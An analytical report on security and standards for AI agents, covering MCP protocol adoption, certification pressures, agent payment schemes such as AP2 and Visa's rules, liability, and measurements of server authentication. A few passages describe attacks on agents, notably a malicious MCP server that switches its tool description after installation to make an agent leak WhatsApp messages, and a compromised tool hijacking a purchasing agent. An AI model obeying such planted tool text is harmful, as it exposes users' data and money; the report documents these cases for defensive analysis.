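None of the main proponents makes the whole argument. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, focus on why agents might fail together. Only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, so many agents will probably run on the same ones and share their weaknesses, which they call "homogeneity and correlated failures". Shared tools and software add to the problem. Developers also test AI systems "in isolation", so they can miss small faults that add up when thousands of agents interact.

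The report also gives an economic explanation for weak safeguards. Companies have good reason to build communication protocols because these make their agents more useful and bring in revenue, but they may spend too little on tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that new protocols could make agents safer, and they don't oppose shared standards. They wrote in February 2025 that most of the risks they described had not yet emerged.

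Security agencies are more worried about whether anyone can check the controls. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States released joint guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the "immaturity of relevant standards" among the factors that make agents riskier, and warns that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate their security reliably. If that is right, a buyer can't learn much about an agent's security from the fact that it passed a test.

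One of the guidance's invented scenarios shows how a control can mislead the people who rely on it. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log records these actions under the trusted agent's name, so they look legitimate and the company takes longer to notice them. But the damage stays inside one company. The agencies mostly use "cascading failures" to mean faults that spread through one organisation's connected agents and tools, which is narrower than what premise 4 claims.

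Financial authorities warn most explicitly that many firms could fail together. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which advises the G20 governments on risks to global markets, studied financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers. It identified vulnerabilities related to "criticality, concentration, and substitutability", meaning how much a firm depends on a supplier, how many other firms use the same one, and how easily they could switch. According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, the board also advised supervisors to watch for shared data and models that could lead firms to act as a herd.

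In August 2026 the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers that advanced AI could make cyberattacks faster and cheaper. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes him as writing that this "could undermine market confidence system-wide", especially because so many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Regulators can't yet say how large the danger is. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the board's admission that limited data and a lack of transparency make dependence on suppliers hard to monitor.

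The board is concerned with suppliers rather than protocols such as MCP. A bank can leave a cloud company that keeps failing, but switching suppliers won't help if the flaw is in a protocol that all of them use.

The board's work also illustrates premise 1. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported in June that the board had proposed 12 "sound practices" for using AI. The board does not intend them as an international standard, but the law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, expects that firms may treat them as a baseline. A bank would then have a reason to show that it follows them, whether or not they make its agents safer.

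*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study published on 3 December by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, provides evidence that reliance on AI is growing. It argues that AI is becoming essential to running energy grids, transport and communications, and that as AI gradually replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. It calls for safeguards now because fixing these systems later could be prohibitively expensive. However, it attributes the growing reliance to AI's benefits and heavy investment, and criticises how few guardrails exist. On this account, firms may be coming to depend on AI despite weak controls, which supports only half of premise 5.

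### When a weak control is worse than none

Critics of the argument often reply that an imperfect control is better than none, which is true if people behave the same way after they install it. Suppose a travel assistant can spend up to £200 without asking, and attackers trick it into spending the full amount in one booking out of 1,000, so the average loss is 20p per booking. The company then installs a filter that it believes will stop 95% of attacks, but the filter stops only half.

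| | Spending limit | Loss the company expects | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | £200 | 20p per booking | 20p per booking |
| Filter, same limit | £200 | 1p | 10p |
| Filter, higher limit | £1,000 | 5p | 50p |

With the limit unchanged, the weak filter halves the losses. If the company relies on the filter and raises the limit to £1,000, it loses two and a half times as much as it did with no filter. It would break even at a limit of £400, because half as many attacks would succeed but each would cost twice as much. The £1,000 limit would have been reasonable if the filter had been as good as the company thought. An accurate test showing that the filter stopped only 50% of attacks could therefore have prevented the extra losses, even with the same filter.

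Economists have argued about this effect in road safety for decades. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) claimed that American drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the lives it saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, and found no significant evidence that people who wore them drove less carefully. Premise 5 is therefore not a safe assumption about people in general.

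The assumption may fit companies that use agents better than it fits drivers, because a company has to decide what its agent can do without approval, whereas a driver doesn't deliberate about how much to trust a seat belt. The security agencies advise companies to start with limited access and extend it as evaluations show that the agent can handle it. This is sensible, but it makes the company's exposure depend directly on the quality of those evaluations. The same agencies consider the evaluations unreliable, which may be why they recommend agents only for low-risk tasks.

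### Young protocols and ordinary flaws

The opposing case draws on several groups, including supporters of industry protocols and some of the agencies that issued the warnings. One of its main claims is that new protocols always start out insecure and improve with use. The NSA compares MCP to early web protocols, which also left much of the security to implementers. The web became much safer, but this took about 20 years. Netscape introduced encryption for web pages in the mid-1990s, and around half of the pages that Firefox users loaded still lacked it at the start of 2017.

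Pendleton and colleagues draw a more pessimistic lesson from the same decade. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. An insecure control system could cut off a town's water, a more serious harm than the password an insecure web page might expose. The comparison with the web is therefore most reassuring for agents that are not yet doing very important work.

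Critics also say most of the flaws are familiar. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to protect them within their existing security programmes. If ordinary security tests can find the flaws, then premise 2 is too pessimistic. The NSA gives the example of MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers. It accepted unchecked inputs, which let an attacker run commands through it. Its developers fixed the problem in version 0.14.1.

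Another of the NSA's examples doesn't fit this pattern. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server, whose tool description led the agent to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. To avoid suspicion, the malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to the harmful one after its second use. There was no single bug to fix, because the trusted server worked normally and the attack relied on the way agents read tool descriptions. The NSA concludes that developers can't fix some of MCP's risks by patching individual flaws. The critics are probably wrong about this type of flaw, though they are right about many others.

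### Shared repairs and the cost of testing

Premise 3 can also support the critics. If 500 companies share a faulty spending cap, the library's maintainers can correct it once for all of them. If each company had written its own cap, there might be hundreds of separate faults, some in small firms with nobody qualified to look for them. But the correction protects only companies that install the new version, and the slow adoption of MCP's July revision suggests that many wouldn't do so quickly. The benefit of sharing therefore depends on companies updating before attackers learn about the fault.

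One can accept the argument's premises and still object to mandatory testing, the obvious remedy. Suppose governments required every travel assistant to pass tests costing £100,000 a year. A company with 10 million bookings a year would pay 1p per booking, while a start-up with 20,000 would pay £5. If start-ups left the market, bookings would be concentrated in fewer companies, and a failure at any of them would affect more travellers. Badly designed rules could therefore increase the concentration that worries the Financial Stability Board.

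Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring less of agents that can do less harm. An assistant that searches for flights but can't buy them could face a much cheaper test. The board takes a similar approach to human oversight. In October it called for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

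### Preparing for controls to fail

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer another way to respond to weak controls. They favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" against AI risks and consider resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them. The essay introduces their new research organisation, STABL, and is not about agent protocols or certificates, but its approach carries over fairly easily. A travel company using it would assume its spending cap will fail at some point, so it would set aside money for refunds, provide a quick way to cancel bookings, and keep staff who can take over from the assistant.

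Even if premises 3 and 4 are true, these preparations reduce the damage when the shared part fails, and the company doesn't have to guess which control will fail. The security agencies similarly advise organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and evaluation methods mature.

The two groups may differ more about how long to wait. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy time, but they warn that protecting the status quo for its own sake prevents improvements. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safety concerns slow AI's spread in high-stakes fields. If they are right, premise 5 is weakest where failure would do the most harm. Pendleton and colleagues, who see AI spreading quickly through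 critical infrastructure, would dispute this.

They do not oppose testing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, stressed the importance of independent evaluation, and STABL plans regular evaluations of its own. Resilience must be tested too. If the travel company's staff have never practised taking over 10,000 bookings in an afternoon, the company has no good reason to believe they can.

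### Five questions of fact

The two sides could settle much of this dispute by answering five questions:

1. **What turns a voluntary standard into a requirement?** Premise 1 needs customers, insurers or regulators to reward firms for showing that they have controls. Critics can reply that an insurer who pays for failures will want controls that work.
2. **Does adopting a protocol bring its controls into use?** If firms adopt MCP or A2A and leave the safeguards off, their confidence is misplaced from the start. If the safeguards usually come switched on, premise 5 is much less alarming.
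3. **What do conformance and behavioural tests detect?** Proponents of the warning think that tests miss the failures that matter most, while critics expect established security methods to catch most of them.
4. **Do audits and certificates stay informative?** They may become less so as firms learn how to pass them and as agents change. If they remain accurate, firms that rely more on certified agents are making a reasonable choice.
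5. **Do shared protocols make failures happen together?** Premise 4 assumes that they do. Critics can accept this and still argue that shared repairs prevent more harm than shared weaknesses cause.

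## What turns a voluntary standard into a requirement

No law requires the travel company to get its assistant certified. But a corporate customer might refuse to buy the assistant without a certificate, an insurer might refuse to cover it, and an app directory might refuse to list it. Each of them controls something the company needs, so each can set conditions. If enough of them require the certificate, the company can't refuse the standard without giving up much of its business.

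The argument about untested controls depends on this pressure existing, but for agents the evidence is uneven. Visa has written rules for agents' purchases and app directories have entry requirements, but much of the other evidence is prediction or comes from companies with something to sell.

### Buyers and governments

A large company that buys software usually sends the seller a security questionnaire. Its purchasing department wants to avoid a breach and, if one happens, to be able to show that it asked the right questions. A seller can answer many of those questions with a single certificate. When enough buyers accept the same certificate, sellers get it before anyone asks.

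Microsoft's security and privacy programme for suppliers added a section on AI in 2024, and it may require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, among other evidence. This condition comes from a very large buyer, but it covers AI systems in general rather than agents specifically. Claims that buyers now insist on certificates for agents come mainly from the firms that sell the audits.

As customers, governments can impose conditions that they haven't imposed by law. US federal agencies can generally use a cloud service only if it has passed FedRAMP, a security review based on NIST's main catalogue of controls. NIST is preparing versions of these controls for AI agents. They are not yet a condition of sale, but an agent maker that wants federal customers may eventually have to follow them.

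### Insurers and app directories

An insurer can check whether a customer meets a condition before selling a policy and again when the customer makes a claim. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers said the manufacturer used it only for the firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. AIUC-1 is the clearest link between a standard for AI agents and insurance, but the organization that wrote it also sells the insurance, so it is weak evidence of what other insurers demand.

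App directories are a better example for AI agents. Tool annotations are optional under the MCP specification, including labels showing whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it. Anthropic requires these labels in its Claude directory, and OpenAI can reject a ChatGPT app whose labels are missing or wrong. Both companies need the labels to decide when to ask users for approval, and users would blame the companies if a listed tool did damage. A toolmaker can still publish an unlabelled server elsewhere, but it loses the easiest way to reach Claude's and ChatGPT's users.

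The official MCP registry requires much less. It checks that publishers control the name they register a server under, and leaves security scanning to others.

### Laws and courts

A government can give a voluntary standard legal weight by naming it in a law, as the EU does through the presumption of conformity. Nevada has required businesses that take payment cards to follow the card industry's own security standard since 2010. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, instead gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's voluntary AI risk framework or a similar one. A travel company with an AI agent could use this defence, but the NIST document named in the law dates from July 2024, before MCP existed.

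Judges can also use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, so a company that ignores a common standard may look careless. But a company that follows one may still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the classic American case on industry practice, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court found these owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind what safety required.

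The nearest AI case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812 after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it did not apply any technical standard. The chatbot also differed from an agent because it only gave advice and took no actions. The claim that courts will hold agent makers to MCP or ISO/IEC 42001 is still a prediction.

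### How an agent proves that someone approved a purchase

Payment standards are closer to becoming requirements because the card networks already have contracts with banks, which have contracts with shops. The networks also have a commercial reason to act. Axios' *Mastercard moves to set the rules for AI commerce* (2026) describes Mastercard's effort to provide the infrastructure for AI shopping through standards, identity and secure payments.

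Suppose the traveller asks her assistant on Monday to watch for a Lisbon hotel room under £250, and it finds and books one for £230 early on Wednesday, while she is asleep. Existing card rules distinguish payments a cardholder makes from payments a shop makes later under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis written with the help of AI tools, explains that this booking fits neither category well, because the cardholder is asleep and has never dealt with the hotel.

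The usual fraud check may fail too. A system called 3-D Secure lets the bank examine up to 150 pieces of information about the shopper's device and behaviour. An agent running in a data centre doesn't type or touch a screen like a person, so the bank may text a code to confirm that someone is there. The agent can't receive the text, so the payment fails.

Google's payments protocol, AP2, replaces the missing person with signed records called mandates. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, describes two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy, and a payment mandate covers how she wants to pay. Each starts as "open", with her limits, and becomes "closed" once there is a specific purchase. In simplified form, the payment mandates for the hotel might contain:

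```
OPEN     signed by the traveller, Monday 18:02
         agent: travel-assistant-17
         limit: £250     expires: Friday 18:00

CLOSED   signed by the agent, Wednesday 03:14
         payee: Hotel Example, Lisbon
         amount: £230    checkout: 9f2c...
```

The last entry is a digital fingerprint of the finished booking, and altering the booking changes the fingerprint. The bank can check that the traveller signed the limits, that the agent she named signed the purchase, and that £230 is within her limit. If she were awake, she could sign the closed mandate herself.

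A checkout mandate might have prevented the San José mistake if it had specified California in a form that software could check. It wouldn't have helped if the assistant had written "Costa Rica" and the customer had signed without reading. A mandate also can't stop a deceptive web page from steering the agent to a terrible room for £249.

### The schemes of Visa, Mastercard, Google and FIDO

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol starts with the agent's identity. The agent presents a signature showing that Visa has approved it, a record linking it to a customer, and a second signature tied to the payment details. Payment Expert (2025) contrasts this with AP2, which concentrates on the payment itself. A related Visa service, Intelligent Commerce, gives the agent a token to use instead of the card number. According to Visa's developer documentation, the user confirms her instruction with a passkey,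 a login tied to her phone or computer.

Mastercard launched its scheme for merchants in October 2025, on the same day as Visa. Digital Commerce 360's *Visa, Mastercard both launch agentic AI payments tools* (2025) reports that Mastercard's scheme registers and authenticates agents before any transaction. Mastercard later developed Verifiable Intent with Google to prove what the user approved. It can show each party only the information that party needs, so a hotel could see the booking without learning the traveller's full budget.

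The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it would develop common specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Google and Mastercard had contributed. People from Mastercard and Visa chair the group doing this work. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still described the main tasks as "work ahead" in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

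| Scheme | What it is meant to prove | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | That Visa has approved the agent, and which customer it serves | Written into Visa's rulebook since April 2026 |
| Mastercard | That the agent is registered, and what the user approved | Terms of its agent programme; its public transaction rules don't mention agents |
| Google's AP2 | What the user allowed the agent to buy, and how it may pay | None unless a network, bank or shop requires it |
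| FIDO | All of these, through common specifications | None yet |

Banks that check mandates one at a time could miss a series of purchases that are each under the limit, as the faulty spending cap did. EMVCo, a standards body owned by six card networks, proposed a remedy on 1 September. Its draft describes "Intent Services", a shared record that banks and shops could consult before, during and after a purchase, for example to see how much of a budget remains. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that the draft creates no new requirements for subscription merchants.

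The schemes partly complement one another, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International began work on a joint way to recognise trusted agents. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that each will keep its own risk controls, so an agent that passes one network's checks may not satisfy another's.

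### How binding the payment rules are

According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's rulebook now requires agents' purchases to use the special token and identity verification that meets Visa's specifications. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the new framework to 18 April. A travel company can hardly refuse to accept Visa, so this is the strongest example so far of a compulsory standard for agents.

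It is still a limited one. If the traveller gives her assistant her card number, Visa may be unable to tell that an agent made the purchase. There is also no well-documented case of Visa penalising anyone under the new rules. Agents' purchases were still rare in April, Payments Dive reported, and an American Express executive said they were mostly repeat or low-value purchases at large retailers, along with subscriptions and bills. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorise payments.

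Mastercard said in 2025 that it would make agent payments available to all its US cardholders by that year's holiday season. Such announcements show that a service is available, but they don't show that shops or banks have had to use it.

Agents can also bypass the card networks by using the x402 protocol to pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. These payments settle at once, and the customer has no right to a chargeback, which reverses a disputed card payment. If Visa's rules became too expensive to follow, some agent makers could switch to a system with fewer protections. Companies in the stablecoin market are also trying to set rules. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that the stablecoin company Rain and about two dozen firms have formed a group to standardise authorisation and risk management.

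### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Proof of approval settles some disputes. If the assistant spends £300 when the mandate allows £250, the bank can see that the assistant exceeded the limit. But if it books a bad hotel for £230, the mandate is valid and may count against the traveller.

Under American debit card law, if a customer gives her card to a friend who buys more than she asked, the payment generally counts as authorised unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting the friend's payments. FBT Gibbons expects the same reasoning may apply to agents, leaving customers without the usual right to their money back. Lande (2026) warns instead, in *New Reg E Liability*, that agents' purchases could greatly increase banks' liability under the same rules. Both are lawyers' predictions, and regulators have not settled the question.

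PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. At the same event in November, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The card networks' rules may instead place the loss on cardholders. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a vendor's newsletter, quotes Visa's rules as making cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

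American Express has made the most specific promise to customers. In April it said it would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's error, provided the agent had sent proof of what the customer wanted. Asked about this, Visa's chief executive said "this is all very early" and that Visa would adapt its rules. Mastercard promised the same protections it gives other card payments. In November, Shopify began giving merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026).

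### What PCI DSS and SOC 2 add to the picture

The card networks have made a private standard compulsory before. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), first released in 2004, sets rules for protecting card data. Each network requires the banks that process shops' payments to enforce the standard, and the banks write it into their contracts with the shops. A shop that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards.

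SOC 2 spread because business customers ask software companies for it, without any such chain of contracts. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed this type of report, which covers how a company protects its customers' data. An accounting firm examines the company's controls against general criteria, but the company largely chooses the controls. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

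| | PCI DSS | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who demands it | Card networks, through banks | Business customers |
| Who pays for the check | The shop or payment company | The software seller |
| Who checks | An approved assessor at large shops; many small ones assess themselves | An accounting firm that the seller hires |
| Who bears the loss | Card-issuing banks at first, which may recover money from the shop through the network | Often the buyer, unless the contract shifts the loss to the seller |

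Under both PCI DSS and SOC 2, the company being assessed pays its assessor, but the two differ in what happens after a failure. The American retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, and within about three months criminals had stolen details of some 40 million cards. Target still had to compensate card issuers, and it later agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that issued Visa cards. SOC 2 has no equivalent system for recovering losses, so the buyer has to negotiate one.

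Visa's agent rules reach companies much as PCI DSS does, while AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates currently spread more like SOC 2 reports. Either certificate could come to spread like PCI DSS if card networks began to require it.

### How requirements cross borders

Contracts can require companies to follow a standard even in countries whose governments never adopted it. Under PCI DSS, a shop must have written agreements with suppliers that handle its card data, so a hosting company in another country may have to comply to keep its customers. The law firm FBT Gibbons advises banks to use contracts with AI companies in a similar way, by demanding audit rights and compensation for losses, but this doesn't show that banks have done so.

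The legal scholar Anu Bradford described another route in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Companies may follow strict EU rules worldwide because Europe is too large a market to give up and making one product is cheaper than making two. Apple, for example, put the EU's required USB-C charging port on iPhones everywhere in 2023. Other governments may then copy the EU's rules. In Bradford's account, the effect requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that is hard to split by region.

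Agents don't yet fit this pattern well. Because the EU has postponed most of its high-risk AI rules, companies have few detailed requirements to apply elsewhere. They can also easily change or withhold software by region. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it initially left out the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

For many online payments, EU rules tie the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee. AP2 still lets a user approve only a range and have the agent sign the final purchase, so the EU requirement has not become the worldwide default.

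The EU could have more influence through its digital identity wallet, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that FIDO and a European project called WE BUILD see the wallet as a foundation for trust in agents, but this is still an aim. Private American rules have already reached Europe, as Visa (2026) announced live agent purchases from independent European merchants in July.

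### Rewards for documents and rewards for protection

Suppose the travel company can produce the documents for a certificate for £10,000, or do the work behind them properly for £40,000. Doing the work properly cuts the yearly chance of a £500,000 breach from 10% to 2%, which prevents an average of £40,000 in losses a year. If the company bears those losses itself, the saving justifies the extra £30,000. If its contracts leave nine-tenths of the loss with customers, the company saves only £4,000 and is better off just producing the documents.

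Questionnaires often reward a seller for documenting compliance rather than for complying, because having the report wins the contract. Directories can have the same effect if reviewers accept a tool's labels without trying the tool. Insurers and courts come closer to enforcing compliance itself, since they look at what the company was doing when the harm occurred. But the threat of liability works only if victims notice the harm and can trace it to the company.

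The card industry used a more direct method, liability for fraud, to move the United States to chip cards. From October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop generally fell on whichever party, the shop or the card's bank, had not adopted chips. By December 2018, Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen 76% at shops that had upgraded, although criminals also moved to online fraud. The networks could write a similar rule for agents, under which whoever skipped the check would pay for a purchase outside the mandate. They would first have to agree on what a valid mandate looks like, which FIDO and EMVCo are still working out.

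## Whether adopting a protocol brings its controls into use

A developer can install an MCP SDK and have a travel assistant calling an airline's tools the same afternoon. The SDK handles the message format, but it doesn't determine whether the airline's server asks for a login, whether the assistant waits for the traveller's approval, or whether either company installs the next version of the protocol. In 2026, several researchers contacted thousands of MCP servers, or read the code of applications that use them, to find out what developers had chosen.

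### What nearly everyone adopts and what many leave out

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) tested 400 servers drawn at random from 7,258 in the official registry that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, the JavaScript library. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 (48.8%) completed MCP's opening handshake, 150 failed, 53 needed credentials, and two were no longer available. A few more might have worked on a second attempt, so 48.8% is a minimum. In the same test, two-thirds of 24 well-known servers chosen by hand worked, so studies of popular servers probably overstate the share of all servers that work.

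The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, and none had a serious error in its schema. But 58.8% of the tools had none of the optional labels that warn, for example, that a tool can delete data. A likely reason for the difference is that a broken schema can stop a tool from working, so its developer finds out quickly, while a missing label breaks nothing. Nearly all servers had labels on either all of their tools (72 servers) or none (122). The official registry doesn't require labels, unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's app directories, and only 37% of the sampled servers with tools had them.

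The same pattern appears in the applications that call the tools. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub, excluding those with fewer than ten stars to filter out toy projects. They developed categories by hand from a sample, then used a language model to classify the rest.

| Feature | Share of applications |
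|---|---|
| Logs at least part of what happens when a tool runs | 90.8% |
| Uses an official MCP SDK | 81.1% |
| Lets someone switch servers or tools on and off | 77.2% |
| Stops for a person's approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |

In most of these applications, the model can therefore run any enabled tool without asking anyone. NextChat, a chat program in the study, logged each call and ran it, while another, ChatMCP, showed a prompt that the user had to answer before the call ran. Developers have their own reasons to keep logs, such as finding bugs, but an approval prompt mostly benefits the user and can annoy them.

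These figures don't cover ChatGPT or Claude, whose code is private and which have far more users than a typical GitHub project. Some applications also have good reason to omit the prompt. An agent that sorts error reports overnight, for example, would be useless if it waited for someone to approve each step. Where an application does have an approval step, users can switch it off, so 37.2% may overstate how often people are asked.

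### How far the July revision had spread

In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 entries at random from about 31,000 in the official registry that listed a usable web address. They contacted the same addresses on 24 October and 24 November 2026, about three and four months after the revision. They sent each server one request that exists only in the new version and one old-style handshake. They supplied no login and ran no tools.

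| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 499 | 400 |
| Both versions | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Demanded a login, version not visible | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among the servers whose version was visible, the share showing only the old version fell almost seven points in a month, from 79.7% to 72.9%. Some of the drop occurred because old-only servers became unreachable. Of the 499 old-only servers, 62 were unreachable by November, and 46 of the old-only servers were on a single host with a connection fault. Among the 540 servers whose version was visible both times, the share fell five points, from 78.1% to 73.1%.

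Actual upgrades were rarer still. Of the 422 servers that were visible at both dates and first recorded as supporting only the old version, 27 (6.4%) had added the new one. Sixteen of the 27 shared one domain, so a single company may have updated them together. Those sixteen and one other had required a login in October when the researchers checked for the new version, so they may have supported it already. Excluding every server that blocked that check, 10 of 386 upgraded, or 2.6%.

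If those monthly rates continued, half of the old-only servers would move in about 10 to 26 months. Two observations are too few to establish a trend, and upgrades may come in bursts when a large host updates. Still, many servers will probably not have installed this version when the next one arrives in March.

Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, who contacted 400 registry servers about four weeks after the revision. Of the 188 that gave a usable answer, only 3, or 1.6%, supported the new version. In the later study, the figure was 27% by November, but the two studies used different methods and the registry had changed a great deal in between. Of the 991 entries in the later sample with a known history, 581 first appeared after Sunkavalli's first round. Much of the growth may therefore have come from new servers built with up-to-date SDKs, and few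 older servers may have converted.

Backward compatibility avoids breaking thousands of products, but it also gives owners of old servers little reason to upgrade quickly. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub pointed out that the main SDKs still work with older software, so most server authors don't need to change anything to stay connected. The maintainers have set a deadline for one feature, however. InfoQ (2026) reports that they have marked dynamic client registration, which lets a program sign itself up with a login service, for removal after summer 2027.

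An old version of MCP can still be secure. In November, 523 servers completed the old handshake, and 338 of them answered with the November 2025 version, which already had detailed rules for logins. But 103 answered with the March 2025 version, and 17 with the original version, which had no such rules. Even the newest version number shows only which rules a server could follow, because MCP doesn't require a server to have a login.

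### How many servers ask for a login

The largest count comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and kept the 7,973 that responded correctly to an MCP handshake. About 40.6% of these servers showed their tools without requiring a login, 30.5% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or an API key. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

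Padilla (2026) tested MCP servers for OAuth logins in *Exposed by Design*. Working alone in July 2026, he gathered addresses from eleven sources, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them, of which 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth login. The figure covers only OAuth, so some of the 380 may have required another kind of login. If none did, the result would be hard to reconcile with the 292 out of 1,000 registry servers that refused access to Wang and colleagues in October.

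The two results are compatible because the researchers counted different things in different groups of servers. A server that requires an API key instead of OAuth is part of Padilla's 91.8%, but it can still reject anyone without a key. Padilla also excluded servers that required a login on first contact, because he never used credentials. Wang and colleagues kept every server in their sample, including those that refused their requests.

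In a group of 100 servers with the mix that Zhou and colleagues found, 41 would be open, 30 would have OAuth and 29 would use a key or token. Of these, 59 would refuse strangers and 70 would lack OAuth. Discarding every server that refuses strangers would leave only the 41 open ones, raising the share without OAuth from 70% to 100%. Padilla's screening can't have been quite this strict, since 34 of the servers he tested had OAuth, but it also raised his figure.

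In his paper's 21 July round, 106 of the 464 servers he confirmed (23%) let callers use their tools without any credentials, which is a more useful number for comparison.

The source of the sample also matters. Internet scans pick up forgotten experiments and internal systems exposed by accident, while developers list servers in the registry because they want others to find them. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 addresses from the official registry and from Smithery, a company that hosts and lists MCP servers. Of the 76 that were reachable, 63 required a login and seven were open.

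| Study | Servers | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 from internet scans | Showed tools without a login | 40.6% |
| Padilla, tested servers | 414, after excluding those that demanded a login at first contact | Had no OAuth | 91.8% |
| Padilla, 21 July | 464 from eleven sources | Let callers use tools without credentials | 23% |
| Sohail | 76 reachable, from two registries | Showed tools without a login | 9% |
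| Wang and colleagues, October | 1,000 random registry entries | Refused to answer without a login | 29% |

The 29% figure is a minimum for the share of servers that require a login, because a server can answer the opening request without one and ask for it later. In October, 37 of the old-only servers completed the old handshake without a login but required one for the new-version request. The other 71% may therefore not all be open.

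None of the studies weights servers by use, so a student's abandoned project counts the same as a bank's server that handles a million calls a day. The busiest servers seem likely to be the best protected, though nobody has shown this. If so, most calls from agents could go to servers that require a login, even if 40% of servers didn't.

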